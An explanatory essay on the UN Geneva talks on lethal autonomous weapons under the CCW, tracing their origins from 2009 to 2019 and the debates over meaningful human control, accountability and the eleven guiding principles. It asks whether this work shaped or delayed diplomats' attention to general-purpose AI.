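# How the UN talks on autonomous weapons shaped diplomats' understanding of military AI

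## The weapons talks, general-purpose AI and the claim to be tested

Since 2014 governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. For many foreign ministries these talks were the first sustained work on artificial intelligence, and they covered only one military use of it. More than a decade later, the most capable AI systems are general-purpose models made by private companies, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of firms make many of the decisions that matter most (what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, when to release it). These firms would not be parties to a weapons treaty, which is made between states, and their products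 are not weapons.

Years of work on autonomous weapons may have made diplomats slow to notice general-purpose AI. This claim is hard to test, partly because several of its terms have a narrower meaning in Geneva than elsewhere.

### What the Geneva talks cover

Suppose a crew launches a drone to search a stretch of coast for air-defence radars and dive into any it finds. The crew has chosen the area and the type of target but not the particular radar, and it may not know that the drone has found one until after the strike. That drone is an autonomous weapon system (AWS), which diplomats often call a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). A drone whose pilot picks each target from a video feed is not an AWS, no matter how much of its flying is automated.

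The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and, so far, five protocols that each restrict particular weapons. Its parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* sets out. Despite the name, any party can attend, and 80 to 100 governments usually do, along with the Red Cross, academics and campaigners.

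The GGE works by consensus, so one objecting state can keep a sentence out of a report. In Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a former member of the US delegation describes how delegates bargain late into the last night, settle some of the wording and drop whatever still lacks agreement. The group adopted a substantive report this way in September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold,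 2026) reports that two months later Russia refused the word "negotiate", and states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The UN General Assembly, by contrast, votes and can pass a resolution over objections.

This makes it harder to use the Geneva documents as evidence of what diplomats thought. A topic may be missing from a GGE report because nobody raised it, or because one delegation had it removed at the last minute when most wanted it included.

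Consensus has also slowed the search for a definition. At the end of 2025 delegates were working from the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". The coastal drone would qualify, because the draft includes weapons even when a person sets the parameters of the target. News reports of the September 2026 agreement, such as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described the text as "defining" these weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used the more careful word "characterization". The group sent its text forward without prejudice to later discussions, so states have a shared description but still no treaty definition.

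The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and the GGE starts from the principle that this law already applies in full to autonomous weapons. Under IHL, people who plan an attack have three main duties. They must distinguish civilians from fighters and aim only at military targets. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, which means checking the target, choosing means that spare civilians where possible, and calling off the attack if the facts change. Each duty requires a judgement about a particular place and moment. With the coastal drone, the commander makes that judgement at launch, based on a forecast, but the drone may strike hours later, when a fishing boat has tied up next to the radar. This problem led to the long argument over "meaningful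 human control", the idea that people must keep real control over each use of force.

The sentence that describes the weapon does not contain the word "AI". A simple sensor and a fixed rule might satisfy the description, while much military AI falls outside it. The most troublesome case is the decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, point out that the GGE's characterisation would not cover such software, although some participants think it raises similar legal and humanitarian concerns and belongs within the group's mandate. They give Israel's reported use of such software in Gaza as an example. They explain the reluctance to include it by noting that the group took years to reach even an informal description of an AWS, and that adding decision support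 could force it to start again.

### One model, many users

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models and systems that generate text, images, audio or other data, and that people often adapt to particular jobs. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI as better ones appear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda linked to a meeting of AI safety specialists in May 2026, uses the terms in the same way and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars from its scope.

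A drone that hunts radars has more in common with the self-driving car than with the chatbot. The two fields have therefore drawn their boundaries so that each leaves out most of what the other studies: AI safety researchers set narrow machines aside, and weapons diplomats set aside software that does not itself attack anything. Someone who knew only one of the two literatures could work on "AI risk" for years and hardly meet the other. (The subjects can still meet in one machine, if an engineer builds a general-purpose model into a weapon.)

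One model can serve an office, a hacker and a military staff because its developer does not fix the task in advance. Training on a very large body of text and code gives the model a broad ability to read, write and program, and the user then describes the job in ordinary language. The same model may help a clerk find conflicting clauses in contracts, an intelligence officer work out from intercepted messages who reports to whom, a programmer find a weak point in her own code so that she can repair it, and an intruder find one in somebody else's. Developers train models to refuse some requests and can bar some uses by contract, but these limits vary by firm and can change from one release to the next.

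There is evidence for each of these users. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week in early 2026. They also cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. For military users, Chesterman points to the public dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the department not to use the firm's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

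A weapons treaty restricts a kind of object or a way of using it. It has little to restrict in a general-purpose model until somebody connects the model to a weapon or gives it to a targeting staff. By then, a company has already trained the model and put it on sale.

### Who goes to Geneva, and who handles AI policy

Job titles in the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's GGE give a fair idea of who was learning about AI in these meetings. Ambassadors led most delegations, and several of them were accredited to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing body for arms-control negotiations. The delegations also included arms-control officials from foreign ministries, lawyers and officers from defence ministries, and a few defence scientists. Six of the fourteen Americans had legal titles. Iraq sent four officials from its mine-action directorate, a natural choice because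 the treaty under which the talks were held also regulates mines. Some governments evidently saw the meeting as mainly about weapons, with AI as a secondary subject.

Other government offices usually handle AI policy. The ministers who wrote forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were Britain's minister for AI and online safety, from the science and technology department, and India's minister for electronics and information technology. Australia's representative on the panel advising that series of reports was a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). None of these offices appears in the three countries' 2019 GGE delegations. Britain sent defence officials and members of its disarmament mission, India sent representatives of its foreign and defence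 ministries, and Australia sent representatives of its foreign affairs, defence and attorney-general's departments.

The comparison is rough because it sets a foreword beside a negotiation, and the two sets of names are six or seven years apart. There are also exceptions, such as Algeria, which brought its research ministry in 2019 and, on the United Nations (2025) list for that November's meeting of CCW parties, its posts and telecommunications ministry as well. But the pattern fits Chesterman's observation, in his review of a book by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, that much of the discussion of military, everyday civilian and advanced AI takes place in "discrete epistemic communities", groups of specialists who share a body of knowledge and talk mostly among themselves.

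Small states cannot divide the work so clearly. In 2019, Djibouti and Latvia each listed only their ambassador. Côte d'Ivoire's ambassador was also accredited to the World Trade Organization and the other international organisations in Geneva. In a government with a separate digital ministry, the hours a disarmament lawyer spends on autonomous weapons probably take no attention away from the AI policy staff's work. But a one-person delegation that attends ten days of GGE meetings a year misses other work on those days.

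### Three claims that can come apart

A frame is a shared way of describing an issue. It defines what counts as the problem, who is responsible and which remedies fit. In the weapons talks, the problem is a machine that attacks without a person choosing the target. The state and the commanders who use the machine are responsible, and the remedies are legal limits and some form of human control.

A frontier model fits this frame badly. Its danger may lie in an ability that nobody planned, and a company decides whether to release it. The usual remedies include testing before release and safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues. The word "control" also has a different meaning. Disarmament diplomats use it for a commander's control over a weapon, while Bengio and colleagues treat "loss of control" as a risk from malfunctions in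 general-purpose AI, in which no one could direct or stop the system. A delegate who tells the General Assembly that humans must stay in control of AI could mean either.

The suspicion about the Geneva talks combines three claims: that diplomats learned to equate AI risk with autonomous weapons, that this drew their attention away from general-purpose AI, and that they later adapted this view of AI risk. Any of them could be true while another is false.

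Speeches in the GGE cannot establish that diplomats equated AI risk with autonomous weapons, because the group's mandate keeps speakers to that subject. Better evidence comes from settings where they could choose what to talk about, such as General Assembly speeches, Security Council debates and written replies to UN consultations. The claim would be supported if governments active in the GGE named autonomous weapons in these settings as the danger of AI and said little about any other. The support would be stronger if governments less involved in the GGE spoke more broadly in the same debates. Early statements by the active governments about surveillance, discrimination or disinformation would count against the claim. So would a ministry whose digital officials took a wide view of AI risk while its disarmament officials kept to their brief, because those officials would have divided the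 work rather than confused the two subjects.

Displacement is the hardest of the three to show, because it concerns what would have happened without the weapons talks. The order of events proves little. Chesterman dates serious consideration of advanced models to around 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and the public and politicians began to pay attention, so a foreign ministry's silence on the subject in 2018 can be explained without the weapons talks. Stronger evidence would be a proposal on wider AI risks that states turned down because the CCW was already dealing with AI, or a ministry that kept its only AI specialist on weapons after 2022. It would also help to find that states deeply involved in the GGE took up general-purpose AI later than similar states that had stayed away.

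SIPRI's researchers describe something similar to the rejected proposal. Participating states argued that the GGE should at least complete its mandate, due to expire in 2026, before anyone started parallel processes. But those processes were also about autonomous weapons, so this shows that states were protecting a forum, not that one subject was crowding out another.

The displacement claim would be weaker if the record showed that the states that led on weapons kept pace on general-purpose AI, or that separate officials handled the two. It would also be weaker if another cause explained the delay equally well, such as rivalry between the great powers or unfamiliarity with the technology. There is some reason to doubt the claim for large ministries, because the GGE met formally for 30 days in the three years from 2024 to 2026, by in den Bosch's count, though preparation and his many informal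 consultations took additional time.

Diplomats could have adapted the frame whether or not it displaced anything. To show that they did, one would have to trace wording on human judgment, accountability or a system's life cycle from GGE papers into texts on military AI as a whole, or on civilian AI, ideally through some of the same officials. Extending a concern about the use of force to decision-support software would be a modest adaptation. It would be a much larger one to apply Geneva's language of control to a model that its own developer cannot reliably restrain, and showing this would take evidence that the speakers had understood the new problem. The claim that diplomats adapted the frame would fail if other ministries had written the newer texts from other sources, or if the familiar phrases had been carried over without changing who must do what.

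Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, since anyone might use the phrase "human control". PEACEMOMO and the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung linked the two subjects more explicitly during the September 2026 session, at a lunchtime event that compared the EU and South Korean AI laws and drew implications for the weapons talks, according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But these are civil society groups, and they were applying ideas from civilian AI law to the weapons talks, while the claim requires influence in the opposite direction.

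## 2009 to 2013: How autonomous weapons became a question for disarmament diplomats

Academics were worrying about autonomous weapons well before governments were. In 2009 a group of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and Chesterman dates the first efforts at global regulation of AI from about then. The worry itself was older. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare three campaigns against weapons and point to scholars such as Jürgen Altmann, who raised military AI in 2004 in an article on nanotechnology. (Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so their criticisms of the later campaign come from somebody who shares its aims.)

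For its first few years ICRAC mostly addressed other experts. Rosert and Sauer find that the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch, a large international rights organisation, adopted it in 2012. They treat Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross as gatekeepers in this field, since international rule-making followed when the two took up small arms but not when they neglected depleted uranium. This pattern may partly arise because organisations with limited staff tend to pick causes they think they can win.

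### What the experts were discussing in 2012

In the summer of 2012 the political scientist Charli Carpenter spent a week in Chautauqua, New York, with a different group of specialists. These lawyers, philosophers and engineers were loosely affiliated with CETMONS, a consortium of six ethics centres whose working group on autonomous weapons had published a paper the year before. They debated cyber-warfare, military robotics, non-lethal weapons and human augmentation. Carpenter described the week in a short blog post, Duck of Minerva's *Field Reports* (2012).

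Carpenter set out three positions on lethal robots. ICRAC and the organisation Article 36 wanted a complete ban. The CETMONS group seemed to be asking how to regulate the weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought they could make war more humane, roughly because a machine feels no fear or anger and can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot.

The meeting's rules kept Carpenter from saying who had argued what, and her post doesn't show how much support each position had. But it shows that a ban was still one option among several, and that some specialists saw autonomous weapons as one item on a longer list of new military technologies. When the subject reached diplomats in Geneva fifteen months later, the other technologies had been dropped. But nothing on the list resembled general-purpose AI, so keeping the longer list would not by itself have prepared foreign ministries for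 it.

### "Losing Humanity" and the Pentagon's directive

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published "Losing Humanity", a 50-page report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons in advance. In its launch statement, Human Rights Watch (2012) called them "future weapons" and objected mainly that they would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians and would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. If such a weapon killed a family by mistake, a court might find nobody at fault, because the commander did not pick the target and the programmer did not foresee the error. The law would then do less to deter future mistakes.

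The press focused on the more vivid part. A news report the same day, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), opened with "Hollywood-style robots" that shoot people without permission from their handlers. Its photograph showed an experimental US Navy drone parked at an air station in Maryland.

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, the first government policy on the subject according to JURIST's *UN concludes first multilateral meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014). The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it required senior officials to approve some proposed systems. It did not ban autonomous weapons.

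Its definition has probably mattered more than its rules. According to Rosert and Sauer, it is the source of the idea that a weapon is autonomous if it both selects and attacks a target without human intervention. The Red Cross and the campaigners later adopted the same idea. So although the Pentagon and its critics disagreed about what to do with these weapons, they largely agreed on what they were, which made a diplomatic discussion much easier to start. The shared definition also meant that both sides saw the danger in the moment when a machine picks a target and fires.

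### Why the campaign asked for so little, so loudly

Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and five other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, a month before the report came out, and launched it publicly in April 2013. By November 2013 it had 44 member organisations in 22 countries. Its goal was a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign's *Campaigners Kit* (2020) says that this goal never changed, and that a "positive way" to express it is as keeping meaningful human control over weapons and the use of force.

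Campaigners had practical reasons to make a single demand and to give the weapons a lurid name. Rosert and Sauer draw on earlier research which found that effective campaign messages are simple, concrete and emotional. The campaign against anti-personnel mines had such a message (mines maim civilians), along with photographs of people who had lost limbs. Autonomous weapons had no known victims and no recognisable shape, so the phrase "killer robots" gave people something to picture.

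The organisers' experience also gave them reason to seek a ban. Several had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and the landmine campaigners had published lists of governments that supported or opposed their campaign. To make such a list, campaigners needed to ask governments a yes-or-no question. A demand to govern all military uses of AI would have covered supply software and aircraft maintenance, which hardly anybody wanted to ban, and a government could have endorsed it without giving anything up.

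The name had a cost that showed up fairly early. Rosert and Sauer note that it made the weapons sound like science fiction, which let opponents of a ban dismiss the talks as premature. (Complaints that the image distorts the wider debate on military AI came later.)

### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

The UN first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights issue. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that he raised many objections to the technology and called for national moratoria. A moratorium is weaker than a ban because a government that pauses work can still decide later that the weapons are acceptable.

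The Human Rights Council would have been an odd place to negotiate an arms treaty, but it deals with more than war. Police must also respect the right to life, and an armed robot at a demonstration would raise much the same objection as one on a battlefield. Human Rights Watch still held this view a year later. JURIST reports that the group's 2014 study condemned the use of such weapons by police as well as armies.

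In October 2013 governments made statements on autonomous weapons for the first time in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The campaign spoke there on 29 October. It asked states to give the CCW a "broad and purposeful mandate" at the treaty's annual meeting two weeks later, according to UNA-UK, a United Nations association that belonged to the campaign.

France chaired that meeting, and its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, had been consulting governments informally. On Monday 11 November he proposed a three-day meeting of experts, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reports. On Thursday the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, supported the proposal and repeated the call for a comprehensive ban (*Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, Wareham, 2013). The parties adopted the proposal on Friday afternoon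 (*Nations agree to take on killer robots!*, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013), less than a year after "Losing Humanity" was published. By then the planned expert meeting had been extended to four days.

The 117 parties had agreed only to hold an informal meeting in May 2014 on "questions related to emerging technologies" in the field of LAWS, according to the text published by Just Security. The chair would report on the meeting "under his own responsibility", so no government would have to accept his summary as its own view. The text contained no reference to negotiations. The campaign nevertheless welcomed the decision as the start of a process that should end in a ban.

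The CCW appealed to the campaign because its members included the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Britain and France, and a ban without them would have left out most of the countries likely to build the weapons. A well-known drawback was that CCW members had failed to agree on bans of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and in both cases the states that wanted a ban had written a treaty elsewhere. But the CCW had once banned a weapon early, and advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite that case.

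### The blinding-laser precedent

In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, which forbids laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and bans their transfer. Rosert and Sauer class it as a preventive ban, although armies had already used some variants of these weapons in battle.

The ban on blinding lasers took about twenty years. When the lasers came up at a diplomatic conference in the 1970s, delegates treated them as one of several future weapons, and they seemed less urgent than napalm, which was already being used on people. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986. The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects, and relied on persuading governments rather than shaming them. Its argument was easy to grasp because the injury is permanent, no prosthesis can replace an eye,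 and almost anyone can imagine going blind.

The United States first opposed a ban and then led the support for one, but it wanted a narrow text. France and Germany proposed to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. The Americans and British wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind permanently, which would exclude accidental injuries, and the American position prevailed in a closed meeting. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide munitions.

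Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who specialises in IHL, considers this the right model. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), she argues that states foresaw a capability, judged its defining effect unacceptable, and banned it while keeping the technology's legitimate uses. She thinks they could do the same again by banning systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control and strictly regulating other autonomous functions.

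Rosert and Sauer think the comparison with blinding lasers is misleading, and their reasons are hard to answer. Blinding lasers cause a characteristic injury that doctors can describe to a conference, whereas a missile that chose its own target leaves the same wounds as one that a pilot aimed. A blinding laser is also a recognisable device, but autonomy is a function that a crew might switch on for one mission and off for the next without changing how the drone looks from outside.

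The legal argument against autonomous weapons is also weaker than the one against the lasers, which rested on an old rule against causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. Campaigners against autonomous weapons mainly argued that the machines could not tell civilians from fighters, an argument they borrowed from the landmine campaign. That may be true of a given machine, but it depends on the engineering, and better sensors could undermine it. Rosert and Sauer point out that even opponents of autonomous weapons accept that some uses might be lawful.

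Governments would also probably give up far more military capability by renouncing autonomous weapons than they did by renouncing blinding lasers. The states that gave up blinding lasers kept nearly every other use of lasers. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to need fewer personnel, work without a communications link, and react faster than any human operator.

Nunn's proposal meets one of these objections, because it regulates what a system may do rather than a type of device. It doesn't address the objections that autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury and that restricting them would require militaries to give up something useful. The laser ban was good evidence that the CCW could act early, but a rather weak basis for expecting it to do so on autonomous weapons.

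### How the forum fixed the question

Nunn describes the CCW's method as finding a characteristic of a weapon that tends to cause unlawful effects and then setting limits on it. The clearest example is Protocol I, which bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect. The Arms Control Association's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* reported that the 2013 mandate put the new talks "in the context of the objectives and purposes" of the CCW. This context shaped much of what diplomats would and would not discuss.

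Because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulates weapons, delegates had to start with a weapon. Decision-support software had no obvious place on the agenda, since it injures nobody by itself. The treaty is about excessive injury and indiscriminate effects, so delegates then had to consider what the weapon does to people in war. They used international humanitarian law to judge the conduct of the commander who launches it and the harm to civilians nearby. Police use, which belonged naturally in the Human Rights Council, became a side issue. Any eventual rule would be a protocol binding states, so it would apply to the company that wrote the software only through national law or a procurement contract.

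The CCW covers conventional weapons, so nuclear command fell outside its scope. This excluded software used to warn a president of incoming missiles, even though such software could do more harm than any drone.

Escalation dropped out of the discussion less obviously. If two navies' automated patrol boats fired on each other after a sensor error, and each hit a warship without hurting civilians, the rules that protect civilians might not have been broken, but the two countries would be fighting. IHL governs how people fight, and little of it concerns how wars start. Supporters of a ban did warn about arms races and unstable crises, and the loose phrase "questions related to emerging technologies" would have let any delegate repeat the warning. But a protocol modelled on those for blinding lasers or undetectable fragments offered no remedy for these risks.

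The CCW probably reinforced this narrow focus more than it created it. Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon and the campaign were already concentrating on weapons that select and attack targets before France proposed the mandate. Heyns's proposed moratoria and the "broad" mandate that the campaign requested concerned the same weapons. None of these proposals covered AI more generally, so the November 2013 decision did not displace a broader one.

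The diplomats also probably did not think they were starting work on AI policy. The two paragraphs they adopted mention "emerging technologies" but not artificial intelligence. Chesterman, writing with hindsight in 2026, calls this the beginning of global AI regulation. A disarmament ambassador in 2013 would have seen autonomous weapons as one more weapon on the CCW's agenda, with four days set aside to discuss them the following May.

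## 2014 to 2019: What the Geneva meetings taught diplomats

Delegates from 86 governments attended the four-day meeting in May 2014, but few of those governments had a policy on autonomous weapons. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, counted only 48 states that had ever publicly given a view on them. Brazil's ambassador, who chaired the session on ethics, called the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics "fundamental". By November 2019 the CCW's parties had adopted eleven guiding principles, and their delegates were arguing over whether human "judgement" means the same as human "control".

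### What each meeting settled

The 2014 meeting ended without an agreed text, as planned. Its chair, Simon-Michel of France, wrote a four-page report listing possible next steps, from exchanging information to a pre-emptive ban. He recorded that most delegations thought it was too early to define the weapons. He also noted the idea, which appears in the Pentagon's directive, that autonomy means selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan asked for a ban. No government said it was developing such weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their advantages.

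Boulanin and Grip report in *Humanitarian arms control* that Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing" that November, but the parties agreed to five more days of talks in April 2015. At a third informal meeting, in 2016, states unanimously recommended a formal group, according to UNA-UK, and the CCW's review conference created the GGE that December. Three years of expert meetings had settled little beyond where and how states would talk. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states deliberately kept the GGE's mandate broad because they still disagreed about the nature of the problem.

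Budget troubles twice delayed the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as Bode and Huelss (2017) note. When the group met in November 2017, it agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states are responsible for the weapons they deploy. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* reports a third conclusion, that the group's work should not hamper civilian research.

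The GGE met twice in 2018 and drew up ten "possible" guiding principles. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. After the April session, *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) described "significant convergence" on the need for new law. But the GGE worked by consensus, and Russia, the United States, Israel and Australia considered existing law sufficient, so this convergence had little effect. The August session ran past 1 a.m. on a Saturday, and *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) reports that delegates agreed on only one recommendation, to continue the next year with the same mandate.

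In 2019 the GGE dropped the word "possible" from its "possible guiding principles" and added an eleventh principle. Its mandate for the next two years was slightly stronger because it included the "development" of parts of a normative framework, as well as their consideration and clarification. Russia had argued that the group had no right to change its own mandate.

### Critical functions and the loop

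Delegates in 2014 struggled to distinguish autonomous weapons from merely automatic ones. Canada found the definition subjective, and the United States saw "no clean dividing lines". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested that delegates instead examine a weapon's "critical functions", meaning acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, made much the same proposal at the meeting.

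To use this idea, a diplomat lists the tasks involved in using a weapon and works out whether a person or the machine performs each one. Nobody objects to automating take-off, navigation or searching. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin find that by 2019 states generally agreed to concentrate on selecting and engaging targets. That August, however, Russia insisted that autonomy was already common in weapons and was not a key characteristic of LAWS.

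Some governments instead started from the machine's intelligence. In 2014 France spoke of artificial intelligence with self-learning abilities. In a 2017 publication, Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and choosing among courses of action, which no weapon could then do. Bode and Huelss objected that this high threshold let a government renounce autonomous weapons while building simpler ones that also attack without a person's approval, and that these "stupid" weapons needed attention first.

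Their objection was sound, but the functional approach also let diplomats do good work without knowing much about what AI could do. In 2019 many delegations favoured what they called a technology-neutral approach, which concentrated on the person's role and left technical detail aside. Britain's description of a machine that understands its commander's purpose fits a software agent of 2026 better than it fits a radar-hunting drone. If the talks had followed that description, delegates might have learned more about general capabilities, but more probably they would have put off the whole subject as science fiction.

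Delegates borrowed the military image of a loop to describe a person's role in selecting and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify how much the person knows or how long she has to decide. An operator with four seconds to approve a target is in the loop but may be able to do little except agree, and later studies of air-defence crews gave critics evidence on this. Some delegations warned in 2018 against treating the human in the loop as a "silver bullet". The GGE's Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, offered them a diagram called the "sunrise slide", which showed the human role at each stage of a weapon's life: political direction, research and development, testing,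 deployment and command, use or abort, and assessment afterwards. Delegates could use the slide to ask what an engineer or tester should have done years before an attack. Governments could also use it to cite careful testing when asked who would be watching the weapon in battle.

### Control or judgement

Meaningful human control was the idea that delegates came closest to agreeing on in 2014. Countries including Austria, France, Germany, Mexico, Norway and Britain spoke in favor of it, though Germany also asked what it meant. According to Wareham, only India and the United States seemed hesitant in the closing session.

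Five years of talks produced several views of what human control over a weapon requires. The chair's summary attached to the *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2019) records that some delegations tied control to the ability to intervene once a weapon is active. Others replied that every weapon passes a point after which nobody can intervene. Several thought limits on how long and how far a weapon operates could provide control. Another view was that a person's judgement must come reasonably close in time to the attack, because an earlier judgement may no longer match the facts.

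Delegations proposed new terms for the human role faster than they agreed on what that role should be. In 2018 Gill collected their terms in a table of four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces. A delegate could combine them into 192 phrases, from "maintaining meaningful human control" to "ensuring sufficient human participation". The GGE's agenda used "the human element", a term that did not commit any delegation to a position.

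At an event that year, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said there was a basic consensus behind the terms "control", "judgment" and "intervention", according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*. The dispute over wording in 2019 makes that hard to accept. The US delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's final report, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica, and the group settled on "human–machine interaction".

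Control usually refers to a person's relation to a weapon while it is operating, but people can exercise judgement earlier. The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", covers development, fielding and use. A commander could therefore meet this standard by judging that a particular weapon should find its own targets in a particular place, even if no human is involved at the moment of attack.

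China also uses the language of control, but it draws the line between permitted and banned weapons in a different place. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis, China's 2018 submission described LAWS as completely autonomous weapons that nobody can terminate after deployment. By 2022, China had limited its proposed ban to weapons that combine five traits: they are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to evolve beyond control. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that this definition excludes many of the systems China is developing.

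| | United States | China | States seeking a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Unintended attacks and unlawful use | Weapons with all five traits | Machines that select and attack people or objects without human control |
| Human role | Appropriate judgement, at any stage from design to use | Control in principle, "appropriate" involvement in practice | Meaningful control over the critical functions |
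| New treaty | Unnecessary, since existing law applies | Yes, "when conditions are ripe" | Yes, and negotiations should start |

In 2018, delegates examined an artillery shell that carries two anti-tank munitions. A person chooses the target area. Each munition then scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, fires a metal slug if it detects a target, and destroys itself if it does not. Nobody can call the munitions back after release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries. The presenter argued that it endangers a smaller area than an ordinary explosive shell.

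In the American view, the shell raises no special difficulty as long as the commander judges the area well. In the Chinese view, it falls outside the ban because it does not evolve, even though nobody can stop it. Supporters of a ban would have to decide what they mean by control. A government that requires that people be able to intervene should object to the shell, while one that counts limits on the area and type of target as control could allow it if the area is small and the type of target is narrow.

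### The accountability gap

Campaigners had argued since 2012 that courts might find nobody to blame for an autonomous weapon's mistake, a problem diplomats came to call the accountability gap. Boulanin and Grip record that Germany's contribution to the 2014 meeting left open whether the machine, the programmer, the producer, the commander, the operator or the state should answer for such a mistake. Sweden held that a state is legally responsible for the weapons it uses in war, no matter how many people and machines took part in the decision.

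A state may owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no individual had the knowledge or intent that a criminal conviction requires. The German law professor Thilo Marauhn told delegates that the launch of the attack is the decisive moment for responsibility. ICRAC, a group of academics, replied that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon hands part of the decision to the weapon, so the launch no longer establishes what the commander chose.

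The Group of Governmental Experts agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but not on which person should be accountable. As late as 2019, it had not agreed on whether an accountability gap exists. It preferred to rely on a responsible chain of human command. That suits an army, where a colonel answers to a general, but the producer on Germany's list is outside the chain. Delegates asked in 2018 about holding developers accountable, but the principles contain no separate duty for companies.

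### The eleven guiding principles

The principles apply to emerging technologies in the area of LAWS, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In shortened form, they hold that:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS.
- (b) People must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, across a weapon's whole life cycle.
- (c) Human–machine interaction, in whatever form and at whatever stage, should ensure lawful use.
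- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.
- (g) Risk assessment belongs in design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
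- (i) Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Arms-control work under the treaty should not hold back the technology's civilian development or use.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

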